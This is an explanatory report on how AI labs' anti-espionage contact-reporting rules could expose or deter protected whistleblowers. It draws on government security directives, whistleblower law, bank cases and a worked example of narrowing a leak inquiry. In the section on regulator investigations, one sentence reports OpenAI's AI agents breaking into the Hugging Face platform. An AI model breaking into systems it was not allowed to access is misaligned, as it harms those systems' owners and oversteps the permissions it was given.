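# Conflicts between contact-reporting rules at AI labs and protected whistleblowing

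## What contact-reporting rules are and why they can collide with whistleblowing

A contact-reporting rule requires staff to tell their employer about specified contacts with people outside the organisation. Governments apply such rules to people with security clearances, and AI companies worried about espionage have growing reason to adopt their own. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger, whether to a manager, a regulator, a legislator or the press. US federal and state laws protect some of these reports, as do European and British laws.

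The same conversation can fall under both a contact-reporting rule and a whistleblower law. Suppose an engineer at an AI company calls a government lawyer to say that the company has hidden a safety failure. A broadly worded contact-reporting rule would require the engineer to tell the company about the call. Whether this requirement would identify or deter whistleblowers depends on its wording and on which law, if any, covers the conversation.

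### The parts of a contact-reporting rule

A contact-reporting rule must specify who has to report, which contacts count, who receives the report, when it is due, and the penalty for not reporting. An employer can vary each separately. The rule might cover the whole workforce, or only people with access to model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model and what a thief would most want to steal. Reports might go to a small security team, or to a line manager who also decides the employee's pay.

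A notice clause requires only that an employee tell the employer about an outside contact, before or after it happens. A prior-approval clause requires the employee to get permission before speaking, which lets the employer stop the conversation. In practice, advance notice comes close to prior approval, because a manager who learns on Monday of a meeting on Thursday has three days to talk the employee out of it.

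Failing to report a contact is itself a breach, whatever the employee said to the outsider, and it can be punished. In government, Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3) sets out what federal clearance holders must report. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, deliberate failure to report "may trigger an adverse security action" against the person who didn't report. A private company could cut off the employee's access to its systems or dismiss them.

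These rules fall into two broad kinds, depending on which contacts count. A suspicion-based rule requires employees to report a contact when something about it looks wrong, such as a stranger asking for details of an unreleased model. Under an identity-based rule, who the other person is triggers the report, so employees might have to report contact with any foreign national or any journalist, however innocent the conversation. Government contractors can face both. Exum and McEllen list "suspicious contacts" as a requirement separate from SEAD 3 in a briefing on cleared contractors' reporting duties.

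A suspicion-based rule would ordinarily not require an engineer to report a whistleblowing call to a regulator, because the engineer chose to make the call and has no reason to find it suspicious. If the rule is identity-based and names government officials or journalists, the engineer must report any contact with them, whether or not it seems suspicious.

Security staff nonetheless have a good argument for basing reporting rules on a contact's identity. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), says an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. It may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and the warning signs can be subtle, such as a relationship that moves unusually fast or repeated questions about sensitive business. An employee who reports only what looks suspicious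 may report too late. But catching approaches early means collecting a large file of harmless contacts, some of which the employer should not know about.

A rule can also fall between the two. US arms-export rules allow certain transfers of defence data to foreign staff if the employer screens them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that this means regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, business ties, or other conduct that points to a risk of diversion. One chat at a conference would not normally qualify. At the other extreme, an employer could drop categories and require staff to report any conversation with any outsider about the company's work.

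### Why AI companies want such rules

In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). AI companies were already hiring counterintelligence staff. According to Revelio Labs workforce data compiled by Reuters and cited by Ma, Anthropic hired nine people into these roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

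The jobs have multiplied and changed. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). Its 2026 advert for a senior investigator asks for eight years and a US government security clearance. The investigator will piece together evidence from system logs, access records, open sources and interviews, and work with the company's lawyers and human resources staff. Anthropic has turned to US intelligence agencies to fill "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its workforce, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). In the filing for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that state-backed actors might put pressure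 on staff.

Two scandals that autumn made the threat seem more concrete. In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that the engineer had been communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family. In November, Nvidia's chief executive lost the post after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think company secrets were compromised.

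The bugging case gives only limited support for contact reporting. A rule on foreign contacts would have covered the alleged Saudi communications, but a person willing to bug a meeting room is unlikely to report them. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who called for tighter controls on what employees can access. Contact reporting works best with honest staff, who may not realise that a new acquaintance is cultivating them. It also lets an employer discipline someone for concealing a relationship without having to prove that they shared any secrets.

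Government policy pushes in the same direction. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure advanced AI. These partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum doesn't mention contact reports or oblige any company to accept the help. A week later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Just Security reports that Anthropic suspended access worldwide until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. An episode like that gives a company a commercial reason to know more about its employees' foreign ties.

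California law may give labs another reason to have employees report their own contacts. When an employer hires an outside firm to compile an investigative report on a worker, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires written disclosure and consent, and gives the worker a right to ask for a copy. Just Security cites Senate testimony that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A company doesn't need an outside firm to collect reports from its own employees.

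### What security guidance asks for

The clearest proposal for contact reporting at AI companies comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that involves security staff from several of these companies. Security Level 5, or SL5, is a standard meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The task force's preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), sorts every position in a company into five sensitivity levels by its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Employees sign an access agreement before they get access and again at least once a year. At the two lowest levels, the agreement consists of an ordinary non-disclosure agreement and an acknowledgment of monitoring. From the third level up, it also includes "foreign contact reporting" and limits on second jobs, and from the fourth, notification of travel.

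The draft asks for contact reports based on who the contact is, and leaves the detailed terms to a companion document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework. Its own personnel sections include no savings clause (a sentence stating that nothing in a policy or contract limits legally protected reporting). The reports might also reach the insider-threat programme the draft calls for, which coordinates security, legal and human resources staff and can suspend an employee's access when signs of risk emerge. The federal guidance it reproduces describes disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues as precursors of some insider crimes, and an engineer who has spent months arguing with managers about safety could show both.

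The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, based its brief *Foundational Security Practices* on its member firms' published material and on discussions with their security experts. Against insider threats, the brief recommends giving staff the least access they need, requiring several people to approve critical operations, logging and monitoring behaviour, labelling sensitive data, and training employees to notice threats. It does not ask for contact reports. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda built on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, includes vetting suited to sensitive AI work, but the participants did not place it among their top ten priorities.

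As of early December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have published a contact-reporting rule, and no known news report describes one in force. This is weak evidence that no such rules exist, because companies rarely publish their internal security policies. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, which may or may not include a duty to report contacts. Part of the conflict therefore concerns rules that labs have reason to write and may already have written. However, OpenAI has already disciplined staff over what they share, dismissing three researchers after a leak investigation, according to Huxiu.

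### What makes a disclosure protected

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that a law protects from employer interference or punishment. Protection depends on who speaks, what they say and whom they tell, and a claim can fail on any one of these. One statute may cover all employees and another only those with particular duties. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Its whistleblower sections protect employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, so a colleague in sales who reports the same facts may have to rely on another law.

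Whether a disclosure is protected depends on both what it contains and who receives it. An employee with evidence that a company misled its investors can take it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets. An employee who worries that a model is dangerous may have no obvious federal agency to go to if the company hasn't broken a law or made false statements to investors. The law can also protect an employee who gives a document to a regulator but not one who gives the same document to a newspaper.

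Contact-reporting rules can collide with whistleblower laws because they use different criteria. An identity-based rule covers a conversation because of who the outsider is, while legal protection depends on the outsider, the employee and the subject together. An employer that knows only the name and the date therefore cannot tell whether a conversation was protected, and it cannot ask what the conversation was about without asking for the disclosure itself.

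Both sides of the dispute also care about the same information. The Information reports that several AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, have lobbied against legislation that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets could get out. This concern has some basis, because a useful report about an unreleased model often contains technical detail that a competitor would pay for.

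### Why contact with regulators has become likelier

Until the autumn of 2026, an engineer at a frontier lab might have struggled to find an investigator who was already looking into the company. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from AI companies, as Axios first reported (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). CBS News identified the recipients as Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Bot Mutiny's summary of the Axios story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), adds that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents and safeguards. Axios's source expected further demands to "third-party AI organizations", which could include the groups that test the companies' models. By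 26 October, the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

California was also investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI, which he announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted that the subpoena came a day after reports that the FTC's inquiry was likely to escalate. In mid-November the state sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and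 testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

When investigators subpoena a company, its lawyers usually manage the response. If the lawyers arrange an employee's interview, the employer already knows about the contact, so a report adds nothing. But investigators with thousands of pages to read also need people who can explain them, and an employee who sees the company's account in the news may decide that it is wrong. If that employee calls investigators privately, a contact-reporting rule would reveal the call to the employer.

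### Five test contacts

Five cases help show where a given rule or law applies. In each, the same engineer at a US frontier lab believes the company has understated a safety incident and tells one outsider, who is different in each case.

| The engineer talks to | What the outsider can do | Contact-reporting rules likely to apply |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer at the SEC | Investigate whether the company misled investors | Rules naming government officials, or all outsiders |
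| The California Attorney General's office | Investigate and sue under state law | Rules naming government officials, or all outsiders |
| An aide to a Senate committee | Prompt a hearing, a letter or a bill | Rules naming government officials, or all outsiders |
| A reporter | Publish the story | Rules naming journalists, or all outsiders; foreign-contact rules if the reporter is a foreign national |
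| An outside evaluator, an independent organisation such as METR that tests AI companies' models or reviews their safety practices | Check the claim, raise it with the company or publish a finding | Rules naming research or business contacts, or all outsiders; foreign-contact rules if the person is a foreign national |

A rule limited to foreign contacts, such as the one in the SL5 draft, would not cover the two enforcement lawyers or, ordinarily, the Senate aide. It could cover the reporter and the evaluator if they happen to be foreign nationals, which the engineer may not know. Such a rule would interfere most with whistleblowing to European authorities. Kodama and Chen point out that frontier developers are also subject to EU safety rules, which have their own whistleblower protections. An engineer in San Francisco who wrote to the EU's AI Office would be contacting a foreign government,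 so a rule intended to counter spying would require the engineer to report the contact.

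## How a contact report could identify or deter a whistleblower

A contact report can expose a whistleblower by naming them or by giving investigators a clue to combine with other records. An employee who avoids this risk by not reporting the contact breaks the rule, and the employer can dismiss them for it.

### Naming the source

Suppose the engineer calls an SEC lawyer, and the employer's rule covers contact with government officials. Within three days, the engineer has to file a form giving the lawyer's name and employer and the date of the call. The engineer doesn't have to report what they discussed, but a security officer who looks up the name will find that the lawyer works in enforcement, and may well tell the company's legal department. The company now knows that one of its employees is talking to the SEC, possibly weeks before the SEC contacts it.

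An employer can act on suspicion without proof that the engineer disclosed anything, even if the lawyer is only a neighbour or a cousin. Some of its possible responses leave little trace, such as moving the engineer to another project or leaving them out of meetings about incidents. Early warning also helps a company that has something to hide, because managers can agree on their account before investigators ask for it.

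The rule may also deter an engineer from calling the SEC, because they know they would have to file a form about the call within days. If they don't call, the SEC doesn't get their information, and no form is filed, so anyone who later studies the rule will find no sign of the lost report.

### Narrowing a leak inquiry

A contact log can also help identify a source even when no single entry does. Suppose a Senate committee obtains a confidential safety report that 300 employees have read. Without other evidence, each reader has a 1 in 300 chance of being the source. The company then checks its contact log and finds that six of the 300 had reported contact with congressional staff.

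If the probability that the source would have logged the contact is 0.5, there is a 50% chance that the source is among the six people who logged one, or about 8.3% for each. The other 50% is spread over the 294 people who logged nothing, or about 0.17% for each.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. Six entries among 300 people suggest that an employee unconnected with the leak has about a 2% chance of appearing in the log, while the source has a 50% chance. An entry is therefore 25 times as likely for the source as for anyone else, which raises the probability that a logged employee is the source from 0.33% to 8.3%.

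The calculation assumes that exactly one of the 300 is the source, that all were equally likely at the start, and that the source dealt with congressional staff directly. It also assumes that the other logged contacts had nothing to do with the leak. The 0.5 probability that the source would have logged the contact is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 0.9, the probability that any given one of the six is the source would rise to 15%. If it were 0.1, that probability would rise only to 1.7%.

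An 8.3% chance is far from proof, but investigators can also use dates and access records. Suppose they work out that the committee received the report in the first two weeks of May, and only two of the six logged a contact in those weeks. If any entry the source made would fall in that period, each of the two now has a 25% chance of being the source. Suppose also that the committee has a late draft that only 30 people opened, including just one of those two. If the background rate of entries for those weeks is still two in 300, the chance that this person is the source rises to about 84%.

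| What the company knows | Each person with a matching log entry | Each other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| 300 people read the report | No log consulted | 0.33% |
| Six of them logged contacts with congressional staff | 8.3% | 0.17% |
| Two of the six logged theirs in the right two weeks | 25% | 0.17% |
| Only 30 people opened the leaked draft, including one of the two | 84% | 0.56% |
| The same 30 people, with such contacts exempt from logging | No entries | 3.3% |

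If the rule exempts contacts with congressional staff, the log has no such entries, and the probability for each of the 300 people stays at 0.33%. The company can still use access records to narrow the list to 30 people, at 3.3% each, because the exemption applies only to the contact log. But the exemption removes the evidence that would have singled out one of the 30.

At least five of the six employees who logged a contact had nothing to do with the leak. They came under suspicion because they followed the rule, while colleagues who logged nothing became less suspect. Staff who notice this have a reason to under-report, and under-reporting makes the log less useful for catching spies.

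Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that an employee can report to an auditor in complete confidence and still be exposed, because the company sees the audit that follows. If only a few people knew about the problem, the timing of the audit points to them. Richter and Kusner propose that the auditor choose whom to audit partly at random, so that a company can't be sure a report prompted its audit.

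A number, δ, measures the protection. However a company uses the audits to guess whether someone filed a particular report, its rate of correct detections can exceed its rate of false alarms by at most δ. If δ is 0.1, watching the audits improves the company's chance of guessing correctly by at most five percentage points.

This protection makes audits less accurate. Richter and Kusner prove that the obvious method, following the reports some of the time and choosing at random otherwise, barely beats chance. With ten companies to choose from and a δ of 0.1, it misses the most-reported company at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% for a purely random choice. Adding random noise to running totals of reports works better, provided one company has clearly more reports than the others. The guarantee limits only what a company can learn from the audits, so it does not cover a log entry showing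 that an engineer had met the auditor.

### Punishing silence

An engineer who wants to stay anonymous can leave the contact out of the log. In the example, this makes the engineer look less likely to be the source, but it also breaks the rule. The company might learn of the contact later from a phone record, a calendar or papers disclosed in a lawsuit. It could then dismiss the engineer for failing to report the contact, without mentioning what the engineer told the outsider.

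Retaliation cases often depend on why the employer acted, and a separate ground for dismissal makes the real reason harder to prove. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of OpenAI, which in January 2026 fired a senior safety executive within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation, and that people still at the company will draw a lesson from it.

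That dispute didn't involve contact reporting, and outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company enforcing a contact-reporting rule would be in a stronger position than OpenAI was, because nobody could dispute that the engineer had a contact and didn't report it. The engineer would have to argue that the rule could not lawfully cover the conversation, or that the company had overlooked the same lapse by other employees. Uneven enforcement could be good evidence of retaliation, especially under a rule so broad that most staff break it sooner or later. But the engineer would have to obtain that evidence from the company's disciplinary files.

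### Barclays and HomeStreet

Cases at two banks show what employers have done when they wanted to know who had complained. In June 2016 a Barclays director received an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to be a shareholder. The writer criticised the hiring of a senior executive and questioned how the bank's chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with concerns about that person at a previous employer. Three days later a second letter, apparently from Barclays employees, made similar complaints.

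According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, Staley asked Barclays' security department on 28 June to identify the author of the first letter. Senior colleagues advised him the next day not to, because the letter might count as whistleblowing, and he accepted their advice. In July he misunderstood an update from the compliance team and concluded that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. He told the security department that he had clearance to go ahead, and didn't tell compliance that the search had resumed.

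By 27 July, contacts in the United States had supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. Security staff then tried to get video of the purchase but failed, and they never identified the author.

The PRA fined Staley £321,230 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, and the Financial Conduct Authority fined him another £321,200 in its *Final Notice* (2018). According to the Bank of England's announcement, Barclays also had to tell both regulators each year, until the end of 2020, about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In December 2018 New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018). The New York regulator found that Staley had tried to find the writer of both letters, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing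 breach*, but the PRA found that he didn't pursue the writer of the second because it appeared to come from staff.

In this case, a chief executive who was himself a subject of the complaint could order the security department to search for its author. A company would naturally send its contact reports to the same kind of department, so the risk to a whistleblower depends on who holds the reports as well as what they contain. A contact log would not have identified this author, who wrote to the company's own board.

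In 2014, three treasury employees at HomeStreet, a bank in Seattle, refused to alter the results of an accounting test. They and an executive told senior management that earlier accounts might be wrong. In April 2015, the SEC asked the bank for documents on the subject. HomeStreet assumed that a whistleblower had prompted the request, and executives tried to find out who it was by asking people, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of HomeStreet, Inc. and Darrell van Amen* (2017). The bank said it wanted to understand the nature of the investigation.

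A senior HomeStreet executive asked the one treasury employee still at the bank whether he had gone to the SEC and, when he said no, whether he knew who had. Another senior manager asked the executive who had raised the problem the same questions, and he also said no. After that executive left, he asked HomeStreet to pay his legal costs in the investigation, as the bank had agreed to do. The bank's lawyer suggested that he might not be entitled to the money if he had been a whistleblower, and asked three times for confirmation that he wasn't one. His lawyer refused, and the bank then paid in full. HomeStreet did not ask the other witnesses whose costs it covered whether they were whistleblowers.

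HomeStreet had far fewer suspects than the 300 in the example. Four people had raised the problem internally, so if one of them was the source, each would have had roughly a 25% chance of being that person before any other evidence was considered. Whistleblowers who first complain to their managers will often be in a similarly small group of suspects, and a single log entry could then be enough to identify them.

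The SEC found that HomeStreet had broken Rule 21F-17, its rule against impeding communication with its staff. The bank paid $500,000, which also covered its accounting violations, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. In the SEC's *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017), a regional director said companies that focus on finding a whistleblower are "severely missing the point". HomeStreet had already rewritten its standard severance agreement in October 2016 to let departing staff give documents and information to government agencies "without notice to the Company", which a notice clause would forbid.

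### Evidence on anonymity and deterrence

In both cases regulators inferred that people might be deterred, without measuring whether anyone had been. The PRA wrote that if Staley had succeeded, he "may have deterred future whistleblowers". The SEC said it knew of no HomeStreet employee who had failed to contact it about the accounting errors, but still found a violation. This is a sensible way to enforce a rule, since people who stay silent rarely tell a regulator so, but it doesn't show how many reports are lost.

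The best measurement comes from *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh by phone about harassment by their supervisors. The sample was 2,245 workers, according to a summary on VoxDev. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to answer direct questions and others to hard garbling, in which the system automatically records a random share of answers as complaints. If a manager saw a complaint beside a worker's name, the worker could plausibly say that the system had put it there. Researchers who know how many complaints the system adds can subtract them from the totals.

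| Type of harassment | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment thus rose to nearly four times their previous level. Boudreau and colleagues found that removing details of the worker's team from the responses did not significantly increase reporting. This suggests that deleting one identifying field from a contact form might do little to reassure staff if their employer could still work out the source.

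These results show that deniability can greatly increase reporting, but the percentages may not carry over to AI labs. The garment workers were answering a survey about their own treatment, whereas an engineer who calls a regulator has to take the initiative and may face complicated legal questions. The experiment also tested the effect of giving people more protection than usual. None of the participants worked under a contact-reporting rule, which reduces protection.

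Richter and Kusner cite three other studies, published between 1986 and 2013, in which people who saw a greater threat of retaliation were less inclined to report wrongdoing. This association can't show how much a particular employer rule would reduce reporting, and people may not act as they intend.

Evidence from AI staff is weaker still. In a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). The question was about speaking in front of colleagues, where nobody is anonymous, so the results are weak evidence about private contact with outsiders. They do suggest that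 a threat to someone's equity can discourage them from speaking almost as much as a threat to their career.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for employee protections, has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University. It covers barriers to speaking up and channels for disclosure, and is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be available as of early December 2026. Because participation is voluntary, staff with strong feelings about the subject may be over-represented.

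AIWI has also collected the experiences of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous insiders from AI and other large technology companies. These accounts document the harm people suffered for speaking up, but they can't show how many others decided not to speak. In an interview quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, one insider predicted "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". If many staff share that view, a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers would leave much of their fear in place.

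### The case for a narrow rule

Defenders of contact reporting can reply that most of these dangers come from broad rules. If a rule covered only foreign contacts, the company in the leak example would usually find nothing useful in its log, and an engineer who called the SEC would not have to report the call. The rule would still cover some whistleblowing, such as a letter to the EU's AI Office.

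Staff can also benefit from a contact-reporting rule. If a friendly stranger from a conference starts asking an employee about unreleased models, the employee can report the contact and get advice from people who know how intelligence services recruit. The security team may recognise the name from someone else's report. If the stranger later turns out to work for an intelligence service, the early report is good evidence that the employee had nothing to hide. These benefits are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them or the deterrence of whistleblowers at AI labs.

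A narrow rule also has to be clear to staff. *Call on AI Companies* quotes an insider who didn't know their company's whistleblowing procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. An engineer might be similarly unsure whether "foreign contact" includes a British journalist or an evaluator who holds a Canadian passport. Asking the security team would settle the question, but it would also reveal to the team that the engineer was thinking of talking to such a person.

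## Contact reporting by US government employees with security clearances

The US government has had rules on reporting foreign contacts since at least the 1990s, and they are far more detailed than anything an AI lab has published. They apply to people who accept government vetting in return for access to classified information. Most of these people also have legally protected ways to report wrongdoing, although the protections differ between agencies.

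### Directive 3

SEAD 3, the directive on what clearance holders must report, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The director signed it in December 2016, according to ODNI's briefing on the new rules, *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*. The directive covers everyone who has access to classified information or holds a post in which they could seriously harm national security, including contractors, consultants and grantees.

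ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017) requires clearance holders to report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing associations with other foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and any contact with a foreign national in which the two people exchange personal information. Casual public contact is exempt. The directive doesn't define "personal information", so swapping phone numbers at a conference might count.

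Clearance holders must also report media contacts, but only when the journalist seeks classified information or other information that a law specifically bars them from disclosing. The duty applies even if the employee reveals nothing. An official who tells a newspaper about overspending on an unclassified project would not normally have to report the contact. If the journalist then asks for classified details of another programme, the official must report it.

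SEAD 3 does not require clearance holders to report private conversations with American officials, such as a call to the SEC, a Senate aide or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog). The directive's definition of media excludes federal, state and local governments, and none of its other categories includes contact with them. However, the head of an agency can add requirements.

Employees who report a media contact must give the date, the outlet, the journalist's name, and the nature and purpose of the contact. A whistleblower who stated the purpose would reveal the disclosure. Agencies must centralise the reports as far as they can and share relevant ones with authorised security, insider-threat and law enforcement officials. The directive requires agencies to protect privacy and civil liberties, but it has no savings clause for whistleblowers. Employees who fail to report can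 lose their clearance and any job that requires one.

Clearance holders must also report some behaviour by colleagues, including unwillingness to follow security requirements. A clearance holder who learns that a colleague has concealed a reportable press contact might have to report the concealment.

### Private contractors

A 2020 rule added these duties to the regulations for private companies that do classified work (title 32, part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations). The rule's notice in the Federal Register (2020) applies SEAD 3 reporting to all contractor staff with government clearance for classified information. The official online text of the relevant section, eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, still referred to SEAD 3 in July 2026.

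Contractors also have a separate duty, listed by Exum and McEllen, to report suspicious contacts. An older definition of these contacts, in the Defense Security Service's *Reporting Suspicious Contacts*, includes attempts by people of any nationality to get unauthorised access to classified information. Employees sent these reports to their company's facility security officer, who could pass them to the government.

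The facility security officer works for the contractor, so the employer learns of the contact before the government does. An AI lab with classified contracts would have a similar system for cleared staff, covering the contacts the government specifies. Government rules don't require the lab to collect the same reports from staff without clearances, but a security department that already has the forms and database could easily use them for everyone.

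### Directive 119

In March 2014 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, signed Intelligence Community Directive 119 (ICD 119), *Media Contacts*. It required most intelligence staff to get permission from their agency's public affairs office before talking to the media about any "intelligence-related information". If a journalist approached them unexpectedly, they had to refer the journalist to that office, reveal nothing of substance and report the contact. They could lose their clearance or their job for breaking these rules.

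ICD 119 had both a prior-approval clause and a notice clause, and it covered unclassified as well as classified information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Directive Bars Unauthorized Contacts with News Media* (2014) noted that an employee could usually discuss unclassified intelligence matters with a neighbour, but needed permission if the neighbour worked in the media. The definition of media included anyone who published information on national security, so it could have covered a blogger or a research group.

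*Intelligence Community Directive 119* (2014) required each agency to tell ODNI twice a year which employees it had authorised to speak to the media, and to report the topics of any substantive unplanned contacts. In an internal note written five days after Clapper signed the directive, CIA staff interpreted the requirement more broadly, concluding that the agency would have to track all media contacts, authorised or not. They expected to need new IT systems for this.

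Jesselyn Radack of the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, argued that the directive's real purpose was to silence employees, "especially whistleblowers". In comments published in Truthout's *Clapper Directive a Clear Extension of the War on Whistleblowers*, Radack said Clapper should have created safe internal channels instead. Senator Ron Wyden, whose concern was wider, predicted a "chilling effect" on intelligence staff who wanted to discuss unclassified policy questions such as surveillance reform, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *IC Media Policy Should be Revised, Sen. Wyden Says*.

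ODNI's spokesman, Shawn Turner, replied that a review after damaging leaks in 2012 had found inconsistent media rules across the agencies. The Benton Institute's *Clapper signs strict new media directive* quotes Turner as saying that ODNI issued ICD 119 together with a directive on whistleblower protection, ICD 120, so that staff would know how the law protected them. ICD 119 also refers staff to ICD 120.

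Turner's reply partly answers Radack's objection, because intelligence staff did have protected channels. But ODNI's *ICD 120* (2016) protects employees from reprisal only when they make a "Protected Disclosure" to an approved recipient, such as a supervisor, and journalists are not approved recipients. An analyst whose internal report had been ignored could not safely take the problem to a newspaper, and would have had to identify themselves to the public affairs office even to ask permission. Turner's reply also doesn't address Wyden's concern, because staff who want to join a policy debate may have no wrongdoing to report.

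### Protection for talking to Congress

Since 1912, federal law has protected federal employees' right to petition Congress and give information to its members and committees. The provision, now 5 USC 7211, forbids anyone to interfere with or deny that right. An agency rule requiring approval before an employee's private call to a Senate aide would clearly conflict with it. A rule requiring only that the employee notify the agency is harder to judge, because the employee can still make the call and the law doesn't mention notice. The law also sets no penalty for violations, so employees punished for talking to Congress generally have to seek a remedy under other whistleblower laws.

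The National Whistleblower Center (2026), an advocacy group, notes that those laws allow most federal civilian employees to make lawful disclosures to inspectors general and to the public through the news media, as well as to Congress.

Intelligence staff have fewer options. Their first dedicated whistleblower law, passed in 1998, set out a process for complaints but offered no specific protection from reprisal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019). A 2012 presidential directive, PPD-19, added that protection, and Congress later wrote it into law.

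As passed, the 1998 law required an employee with an urgent complaint to notify the head of the agency, through the inspector general, before contacting the congressional intelligence committees directly. The employee also had to follow the head's instructions on how to make contact securely. The agency had a reason to want this, because the complaint might contain secrets, but it also meant that the head of the agency would know in advance that someone was going to Congress.

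### The required savings clause

Federal law also requires a savings clause in agencies' nondisclosure agreements, policies and forms. Under 5 USC 2302(b)(13), the clause must state that the document doesn't change employees' existing whistleblower protections, including their rights to communicate with Congress and report wrongdoing to an inspector general.

That section doesn't cover the National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI, but a provision in annual spending laws does. It bars agencies from spending money to enforce a nondisclosure policy that lacks the statement. Congress has included the statement in almost every spending law since 1988, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026).

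The law is unclear on whether a contact-reporting rule needs the statement. SEAD 3 doesn't contain it, and an agency could argue that a duty to report conversations is not a nondisclosure policy. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that parts of the Justice Department disagreed about which documents needed the statement, partly because nobody had defined "nondisclosure policy, form, or agreement".

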